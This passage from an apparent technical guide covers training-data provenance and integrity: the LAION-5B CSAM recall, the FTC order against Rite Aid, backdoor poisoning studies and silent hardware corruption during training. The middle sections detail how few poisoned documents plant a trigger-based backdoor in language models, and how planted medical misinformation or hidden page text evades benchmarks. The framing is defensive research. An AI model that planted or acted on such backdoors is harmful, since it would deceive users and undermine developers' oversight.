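The search for real attacks suggests a compromise in which a project keeps a changed image if the domain still has the same owner, and discards it if the domain has changed hands since the list came out. That would stop attackers who buy expired domains, and would probably keep most images whose changes were harmless. It would miss an attacker who breaks into a website instead of buying its domain, and registration records don't always show who the owner is.

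Text datasets have a similar problem with their provenance records. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool that uses hashes to link each line of a dataset to its source. In a test where 10% of the lines were edited, 5% were deleted and 5% new ones were added, hash matching identified 85–87% of the original lines, and a comparison by meaning recovered another 10–13%. This helps a project trace an edited line to its source, but it can't show that the edit was harmless, because a line in which an attacker has changed one crucial word may still count as similar.

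LAION assembled the LAION-5B list in 2022 but also computed its hashes late, in early 2023, in response to the study (LAION, 2024). An image that changed in between would therefore still match its hash. A project that can afford the storage should download a list once, inspect the images, and keep the files with its own hashes, so that later changes on the web can't affect its copy.

### Crawls that have no original version

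All of this requires an approved original to compare against. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets, has no such original. Its pages change all the time for legitimate reasons, and no curator has approved an earlier version.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how easily an attacker could get text into such a training set by posting comments under other people's articles. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. To avoid posting on live websites, they replaced real comments with invented ones in saved copies of those pages, then ran the copies through the software that developers use to extract and filter web text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the invented comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters.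 Together, these rates imply that an attacker's comment could get through on about 0.13% of all crawled pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a recent training set for language models. Like the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia, it assumes that the attacker tries to poison every page. A more realistic attacker might want 250 poisoned documents in the training set, which was enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments. The attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, or comment on about 6,300 pages if they chose only pages with comment sections and the crawler later copied them all. They would probably need more pages than this, because Graf and colleagues counted every page with a recognisable comment system, and some of those require a login or have moderators who delete spam. Poisoning through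 adverts wouldn't work, because their text doesn't appear in the pages that crawlers save.

NSA, CISA and FBI advise projects that use crawled data to trust only what appears on many websites. This would do little against automated comments, since the attacker puts the same claim on thousands of sites. A project that trains on a crawl therefore has to accept that some bad pages will get through, and needs a way to remove them once somebody finds them.

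### The recall of LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 because it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. These links could get in without deliberate poisoning because LAION's sources included social media and adult websites, and its filters missed the illegal images among them.

Researchers outside LAION discovered child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the dataset's images with databases of known CSAM and used classifiers and similarity searches to find images missing from those databases. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed none of the material. They reported matches to a US child-protection body and had the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirm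 them where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008.

Detection took more than a year. 404 Media also found public chat messages from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders acknowledged that such images might get into their datasets. LAION complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Both accounts suggest that data publishers should have a contact point for urgent reports and a named person with the authority to take a dataset offline the same day. On the day of the report, LAION took down every copy of LAION-5B and its derivatives that it knew of and could reach, and asked users to delete the dataset or remove the suspected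 links themselves.

Cleaning the list was harder than withdrawing it because LAION did not want to open links that might lead to illegal images. Child-protection bodies keep hashes of such images, and LAION compared these with the hashes it had computed in early 2023 as a defence against split-view poisoning. This allowed it to identify the links to remove without opening them.

| Source of the hashes | Date of matching in 2024 | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
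|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation, Britain | 22 February and 26 March | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 20 March | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel, Stanford | 24 April | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each link once | | | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. It also removed entries matching 399 links from Human Rights Watch, which had reported photographs that might reveal private information about children but were not illegal.

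LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only for identical copies of images that the partner organisations already knew about. LAION calls it a strict upper bound because many of the links are probably dead, but it goes too far in arguing that the figure refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. A resized copy of a known image has a different hash, so the search misses it, and a new image is on no list. Thiel's study also used perceptual hashes and other methods, and found many new candidates that outside bodies then verified. Because resizing changes this kind of hash, a project that admits only matching images loses harmless copies, and one that removes matching images leaves some illegal copies in.

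LAION reduced this problem by removing far more than the matches. A classifier had given each entry a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image was to be unsafe, and most of the illegal images scored above 0.95. LAION deleted every entry above that score whose caption contained suspicious keywords, about 65 million entries. This probably removed some illegal images that were not on any list, along with a great many legal ones.

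The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with 5.5 billion links. To leave out most images that are not safe for work, a stricter version removes entries with a score above 0.45. It drops about 176 million of the original entries. Both versions contain only links from the original list, so the cleaning added no new material to check. Users have to state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either one.

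### Old copies and trained models

Withdrawing the list did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that an open dataset is difficult to clean or stop from spreading when no central authority hosts the images. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete the set or work with intermediaries to clean it.

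LAION could not help these people by publishing the 2,236 links, because that would have created a public directory of illegal images. Instead, a laboratory with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete the images whose entries are missing from the new version. Tens of millions of entries are missing, nearly all of them harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones were illegal. A laboratory that held a random 10 million of the original images would delete about 110,000, perhaps four of which were on the child-protection lists.

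The method works only if the laboratory kept the web address or the original hash of each image. A laboratory that saved only resized pictures and captions cannot reliably match them with the new list, and would have to delete the whole set or start again. LAION also cannot make anyone do the comparison, and it cannot tell how many uncleaned copies remain.

Even when one website hosts the actual files, discovery can take years. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet, which had been available on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019. The site took the images down after a removal notice, but anyone who had already downloaded the dataset could still use it.

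LAION's comparison method covers only data, so it doesn't address models that had already trained on LAION-5B. In his report, Thiel concluded that the illegal images had probably influenced models' output, but he didn't establish how much. He recommended that developers retire models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. Fortune quotes him as asking download sites to drop older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images and that had no safeguards against it.

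These were only recommendations, and nobody coordinated a recall of models. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports, citing TechCrunch, that Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The removal came about eight months after Stanford's advice, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the advice was the reason. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

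### An order to delete a model

A regulator can go further than a publisher. On 19 December 2023, coincidentally the day LAION-5B went offline, the US Federal Trade Commission announced that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. It and two other companies built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers.

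The FTC required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Inside Privacy, a legal news site, lists derived data and models among the things to delete. Deleting a model avoids the much harder task of removing particular images' influence from it, but the company also loses whatever the model had learned from its other data.

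The FTC's main charge against Rite Aid was that it had used the system without reasonable care for the people it might harm, not that it had stolen the images. Among other things, the FTC faulted the company for failing to test the system's accuracy or keep out low-quality pictures. A company can therefore lose a model through poor control of data quality, even if no attacker was involved and it took the pictures in its own stores. The order still needed the approval of a bankruptcy court and a federal district court when the FTC announced it.

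To obey an order like this, a company has to know which models it trained on the images and which suppliers received copies. With that information in its provenance record, it can delete only the affected models. Otherwise, it may be unable to show that any of its related models are free of the images, and may have to delete them all. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and kept no supporting documents. A data plan should require suppliers to record which datasets and models they build from the project's data, and to confirm in writing when they have deleted them.

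## Two experiments on how little poisoned text is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model, however much clean text surrounds them. The paper tested an assumption usually made in earlier research, that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an impractically large amount of text, so developers had some reason not to worry about an attacker who posts comments on thousands of websites and might get only a few hundred documents into a training set of hundreds of millions.

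### 250 documents at four model sizes

The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained each version three times, for 72 models in total.

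Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it at any point in pretraining. Many worse behaviours only become measurable after a model has learned to follow instructions.

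To test the attack, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

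For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. For the smallest, a 600-million-parameter model, they made up 0.0035%, a share more than 20 times as large, but the attack worked a little worse. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the final increase is about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for all four sizes overlap.

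The charts also suggest that 100 poisoned documents is not a safe number. The two largest models began to react to the trigger after about 100 to 125, so the attacks that used 100 may have only narrowly failed. A slightly better attack might need fewer documents.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether factors other than the number of poisoned documents mattered. They resumed training from published intermediate checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, how often it appeared and how densely it was packed. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. The main exception was that examples packed tightly into the same training step had less effect, perhaps because a model needs several separate updates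 to learn the behaviour. On eight standard tests, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Fewer than 100 examples in fine-tuning

Most projects fine-tune somebody else's model, and fine-tuning took even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The team fitted this formula to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples:

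attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of about 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.03%, but the success rate falls by only about four percentage points. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so it is safest to use this one only within the range they tested.

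They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Reducing the rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Neither 250 nor any other number from these experiments should therefore be used as a general threshold in a data plan.

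### How the backdoor fades

More training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but slowly and at a different speed in each model tested. Souly and colleagues took three Pythia models whose backdoors worked almost every time and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The models differed in how the poison had been spread through their training, but the team didn't think three cases were enough to explain the pattern.

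In another run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger also sometimes made the model switch to German. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger often still worked. A tester who didn't know the trigger would then have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

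The results were more hopeful in fine-tuning, where training on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. But a team can measure that improvement only if it knows the trigger.

The results also affect which checkpoints are useful after a compromise. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a training run, the model trains on the first one after about 0.4% of the run on average, so going back to a clean checkpoint means starting again. By 30% of the way through, the model has trained on about 75 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment. A developer who later identified the poison could remove the remaining documents and resume from a checkpoint saved at that point, which would save almost a third of the work. Souly and colleagues didn't test this approach, so the developer would have to test the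 finished model with the trigger.

### Counting documents in a risk score

The share of a project's data that outsiders can write can be a misleading measure of its poisoning risk, because an attacker needs at most a few hundred documents for a simple backdoor. Suppose one project has 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 500 of which came through a public form, and another has 100 million web pages, 10,000 of which have open comment sections. The shares are 5% and 0.01%, so the first project appears to have 500 times the risk. But both accept enough documents from outsiders for a simple backdoor, and the second accepts 20 times as many as the first.

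For backdoors, then, a data plan should record how many documents one outsider could add to each source before anybody noticed. Adding clean data doesn't reduce that number. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs with a more complicated backdoor. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were almost half of the data.

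Projects should also monitor document length. As Anthropic points out, an attacker who is sure of getting one page into a dataset could make that page longer.

The share still matters for attacks that make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes the damage with the formula

relative increase in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × (share of poisoned tokens)^a

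where C and a depend on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also depends on the share. The 101 emails that ruined a filter trained on 10,000 messages would raise the score of "meeting" only from 0.09 to 0.11 in a training set of a million messages with the same proportions. A plan should therefore score the two risks separately, using the number of documents for backdoors and the share of the data for general damage.

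### What a random check can find

A small number of poisoned documents is also hard to find by sampling. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, the largest model in the experiment trained on about 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. The chance that a random check finds at least one is

1 − (1 − poisoned documents / all documents)^(documents checked)

| Documents in the dataset | Poisoned | Checked | Chance of finding at least one |
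|---|---|---|---|
| 260 million | 250 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 260 million | 250 | 1 million | 62% |
| 260 million | 250 | 3.1 million | 95% |
| 12 million | 250 | 10,000 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 300 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 90 | 300 | 93% |

One person checking a million documents at one minute each would need about eight years of full-time work, and would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all the poison. The reader would also have to recognise a poisoned document, which might look like a damaged file. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, a careful reader could check 300 in a day and would probably come across some of the poison. Small projects should check a sample like this before every fine-tuning run.

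A simple program that searched the whole dataset for gibberish would probably have caught most of the poisoned documents in this experiment. Souly and colleagues put them directly into the training data, bypassing the quality filters developers normally use. More natural text is harder to remove. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

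Poisoned documents are far easier to find once somebody has discovered the trigger, because a program can search every document for that exact phrase. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This is true only if the defender still has the data. A developer who deleted the training set to save storage could confirm that the trigger works, but could not find out which documents planted the backdoor or who supplied them.

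### Harder behaviours and later training

The finding has three main limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and its 260 billion training tokens were about an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023. The pretraining backdoors were simple, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass safety rules. It is also uncertain whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

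Souly and colleagues ran a limited test of whether a backdoor survives further training. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, and the success rate of the German backdoor fell almost to zero. But this training corrected exactly the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who didn't know what the backdoor did might not include the right examples.

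Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on the effect of model size. Graf and colleagues added comments to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

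Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They poisoned the pretraining data of models that later became software agents, so that a trigger made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. The backdoor survived a full course of clean training and was stronger in larger models. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the more effective of two kinds of trigger made the 600-million-parameter model issue the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts. By the same measure, it worked on 93% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model.

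One possible explanation is that clean conversations give a model many chances to unlearn a general preference, but don't correct its response to the trigger because they never contain it. Neither team tested this. The difference matters for planning because Graf and colleagues' results suggest that later training protects larger models better, while Hu and colleagues' results suggest that it leaves larger models more exposed.

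Hu and colleagues also show how much the number 250 depends on the task. Their 0.1% poisoning rate was about 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the result was much weaker. With the less effective trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. The evidence therefore supports "a few hundred documents" for simple behaviours measured straight after pretraining. An attacker may need thousands of documents or many more for a complicated action that has to survive later training, though that could still be a tiny share of a web-sized dataset.

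### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

A poisoned model can be dangerous without a trigger. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of a language model's training data with false medical claims written by AI. Any patient or doctor who asked about one of the affected subjects might then get a harmful answer.

The team worked with the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. About 27.4% of its medical concepts come from web sources that nobody moderates, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, describes one of the false documents as an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. It also reports that an attacker could hide such text in a web page's code,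 where visitors don't see it but a crawler may still collect it. Anyone who inspects web data should therefore read the extracted text, not just the page in a browser.

For Llama 2, at least, the researchers only estimated the cost of an attack, although NYU Langone's summary gives the impression that they poisoned both that model and GPT-4 themselves. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a press report, quotes their estimate that poisoning the largest version of Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. At 500 tokens per article, that is 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. The estimate leaves out the cost of getting the articles into the training set.

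It also assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. If the results of Souly and colleagues applied here, far fewer articles might be enough to poison a large model. But they may not apply, because the training data also contains correct statements that contradict the false medical claims, whereas a rare trigger appears almost nowhere else in the data. At these prices, needing fewer articles would hardly change an attacker's budget.

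Artsi and colleagues report that replacing 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8%, but they don't say whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. If 5% of a model's answers were harmful to begin with, the new rate would be about 5.2% in the first case and 9.8% in the second. The press report states that more than 7% of answers were harmful at the same level of poisoning, but this may come from a different test. The direction of the effect is therefore clearer than its size. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, also considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

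The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. A benchmark averages a model's performance over many questions, so errors on a few targeted subjects may barely affect the score. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores could have picked a poisoned one. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmarks cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe, and recommends testing for planted misinformation and comparing the model's answers with medical knowledge bases.

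### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues built a check of this kind with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relationships between named things, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". According to NYU Langone, the check uses the graph's fixed relationships to monitor what a model writes. If a poisoned model wrote that metformin treats measles, a program could look up both terms, find no such relationship, and flag the answer for a person to review.

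The check doesn't need access to the model's parameters or training data, so a hospital can use it with a model from any supplier. NYU Langone reports that the check runs almost in real time on ordinary consumer hardware.

In the team's test, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues report a precision (the share of flagged content that was harmful) of 81.3% and an F1 score, which combines the two measures, of 85.7%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the F1 score and the 91.9% imply a precision of about 80%.

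Precision also depends on how much of the content is harmful. If half of the test material was harmful, a precision of 80% would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless material. If a hospital's model gives 1,000 answers and 10 are harmful, a check with the same error rates would flag about nine of the harmful answers and nearly 230 harmless ones. Staff who review 25 false alarms for every real problem may start to ignore the check's warnings. A hospital should measure the false alarm rate on its own questions before it relies on the check.

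Even in medicine, a graph that stores only which drugs treat which diseases can miss errors. An answer might name the right drug for the right disease but give ten times the correct dose or leave out an essential warning. The graph can also cause false alarms about new treatments that nobody has added yet. Attackers might target the graph itself, too. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated the threat that AI-written text poses to graphs built from the medical literature. Like the training data, the graph needs a hash, a provenance record and a clean restore point.

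The check could keep a service usable while the developers look for the bad documents and train a replacement, but it doesn't repair the model. A flagged answer doesn't prove poisoning, because language models also produce false claims without an attacker's help. A sudden rise in flagged answers on one subject after a model update would be a better reason to investigate the data.

### Subjects without a reference

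Medicine is unusual in having large, structured collections of accepted facts. A similar check would not have caught the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, because no such collection can show whether Citroën is a better brand than Renault. News changes too quickly for most reference databases, and experts disagree about the right answer to many political and legal questions. Other systems don't produce factual statements. A spam filter outputs a label, and a coding assistant outputs a program, which has to be tested by running it.

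An organisation can sometimes write its own reference answers. A company whose chatbot answers questions about office policy could list 200 common questions with answers that the responsible department has approved, and check the chatbot's answers against them after every update. This would catch a changed holiday allowance, but not a false answer to a question missing from the list.

When nobody can write down the right answers, a project can give the same questions to the new model and to an older version that predates the suspect data, then have people review the answers that differ. Most differences will be harmless, and the comparison will miss any poison that both versions share. It also works only if the project has kept the old model and the software needed to run it.

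## Hardware faults and silent corruption during training

Training on sound data can still produce a damaged model, because chips sometimes make arithmetic errors. Silent data corruption happens when a faulty chip returns a wrong result without an error message. The wrong result looks like any other number, so the training program uses it.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance engineers examined a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI projects train on, that nearly always multiplied matrices correctly. They repeated one multiplication on it about 920,000 times. A value that should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰ occasionally came out close to zero, as a large number with the wrong sign, or as infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, so a general test of the chip could easily miss them.

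### How one wrong value reaches every machine

In a large training run, many machines each hold a copy of the same model and train it on a different part of the current batch of examples. Each machine computes a gradient, a list of numbers for how to change each parameter to reduce the error on its examples. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same change to their copies.

If the correct gradient for one parameter is 0.01 on each of 1,000 machines but a faulty machine returns 1,000, the average rises from 0.01 to about 1.01, and every machine changes the parameter by roughly 100 times too much. Developers usually cap the total size of a change, which weakens extreme errors like this one but lets small ones through. All the copies of the model still match afterward, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

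*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) explains that when a hardware fault produces one wrong value, training carries it into every later step, because the next step starts from the wrong parameters. A hash doesn't catch the error because the project computes it after the damage.

### How often it happens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 186 minutes, and about 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption. That is an average of one every nine days, which fits Google's expectation in *Gemini* (2023) that such faults would affect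 training every week or two.

Meta's six cases include only corruption that stopped the job and was traced to its cause. ByteDance has since counted less visible cases too, using Lei and colleagues' detector, which checks some of the calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. Other checks found one more faulty GPU that the detector had missed, and others may remain undetected.

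At ByteDance's rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. A project with eight GPUs would have one in about 28 years. A small project is far more likely to lose data to a buggy script, unless it rents one of the faulty machines.

Testing GPUs before use can miss faulty ones. In Lei and colleagues' study, eight faulty machines had passed an earlier round of tests, and the manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught only two of them. GPUs also wear out. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use.

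### Faulty machines compared with healthy ones

To see what these faults do to a model, Ma and colleagues trained the same model with identical settings on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption, and on a healthy machine for comparison. The healthy machines all produced exactly the same results, so any difference came from the fault.

The faults varied widely. In one part of the calculation, the worst machine got an average of 2.9% of the values wrong, while another made no errors that affected the model for the first 450 steps. To measure the harm from a single step, the researchers copied the healthy machine's parameters onto the faulty one after every step. The gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient.

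Once these corrections stopped, the parameters on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones. The loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, still looked the same, so an engineer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the drift.

The drift did not necessarily make the models worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Training on the same examples in a different order changed the model's answers at least as much as these machines' faults did.

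The exception was one reading task, on which three faulty machines had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss). Two of them recovered, but on the third the spike came near the end of training. That machine's finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. The same faulty machine produced normal models for at least two other tasks, so one good result doesn't prove that a machine is sound.

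These runs were short and used one machine at a time. In a run on thousands of machines, correct gradients from the other machines would dilute a small error, but the run would also last much longer, giving faults more chances to cause a spike. Ma and colleagues saw no spikes in their pretraining runs, and they suggest the runs may have been too short or the models too small.

### From a suspicious step to a restart

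Recovery starts when somebody notices an anomaly, such as a crash, a loss spike or a NaN (not-a-number) value, but many faults cause none of these. Zheng and colleagues deliberately altered values during training and found that monitoring the loss caught only 16% of the faults, after an average of 127 steps. Crashes can also be misleading. On one of ByteDance's faulty GPUs, a wrong value made the program crash later, at a correct line of code. Engineers who mistake such a crash for a software bug can spend weeks searching the code.

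The team then replays the suspicious steps on other hardware and compares the results. Repeating them only on the original chip could produce the same error, or none if the fault is intermittent. The comparison works only if healthy machines give identical results. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The team therefore has to fix the order of the additions in advance and be able to reproduce the order of the data and any random choices. Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

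According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system automatically and immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums (short codes like hashes) from each chip. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. Most alarms are therefore false, but each one requires little more than repeating a step. In earlier runs, Google could take many hours to find a faulty machine and then had to redo many steps. The system now finds one within a few minutes, but only if the fault makes some measurement look suspicious.

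ByteDance's replay system, SDCHunter, divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of machines. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which half is right, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines to identify the faulty half. In a test on real cases, it identified every confirmed faulty GPU, but that test could include only faults that somebody had already found. It caught 91% of the faults that the researchers deliberately introduced, which is probably a better guide to how many faults it would catch in practice.

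The next step is to remove the faulty machine. ByteDance first removes the whole group of machines that contains it so that training can resume within an hour, then looks for the faulty GPU. The team shouldn't put a machine back just because it works after a reboot. One GPU in Lei and colleagues' study passed every test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

Finally, the team loads a checkpoint from before the fault and resumes training. If it notices the fault at once, it loses very little work. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports that recomputing only the latest step limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. If the team notices the fault 1,000 steps after it began, it has to redo at least 1,000 steps.

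Constant checking shortens this delay. Lei and colleagues' detector slowed ByteDance's training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked just a sample of some calculations. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protected the calculations most vulnerable to faults in two small models, which slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. Its tests used simulated faults, which may differ from real ones.

### Loss spikes on healthy machines

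Large models can also have loss spikes when all the hardware works. *COPUS* (2026) describes how Google handled about 20 of them while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model announced in 2022. After each spike, the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had triggered it.

This doesn't prove that the skipped data were bad. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language model, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimiser state (the running record of past gradients that helps set the size of each update). The Ling team also cancelled the update when a spike occurred, but it randomly returned the data to later batches. The model's test results kept improving, which suggests that the data were harmless at another point in training.

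Skipping data may not prevent the next spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found in its experiments that skipping high-loss batches only delayed the instability, which it traced to the model's parameters and optimiser state. A team should therefore not treat a loss spike as proof of poisoning, or delete the data involved without inspecting them. If it skips a batch, it should note this in the provenance record, which would otherwise wrongly show that the model trained on those examples.

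Restarting several times from the same checkpoint can help identify the cause of a spike. When ByteDance's engineers restarted a run ten times, some attempts had no spike and others had spikes at quite different steps. This suggested a hardware fault, which they later confirmed.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the opposite pattern. After a spike in the largest model, the team kept restarting from step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked around there, within a few steps of one another. Restarting from step 196,000 got the model past that point, but new spikes soon followed. Such regular timing suggests the cause is the state of the model and its data, but it doesn't rule out hardware, because some chips fail only on particular inputs. Replaying the steps on other machines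 is a better test for a hardware fault.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent saving takes time away from training, while infrequent saving means that each crash destroys more work. If C is the time needed to save a checkpoint, M is the average time between failures and T is the time between checkpoints, the share of time lost is approximately

C / T + T / (2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a crash comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

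T = √(2 × C × M)

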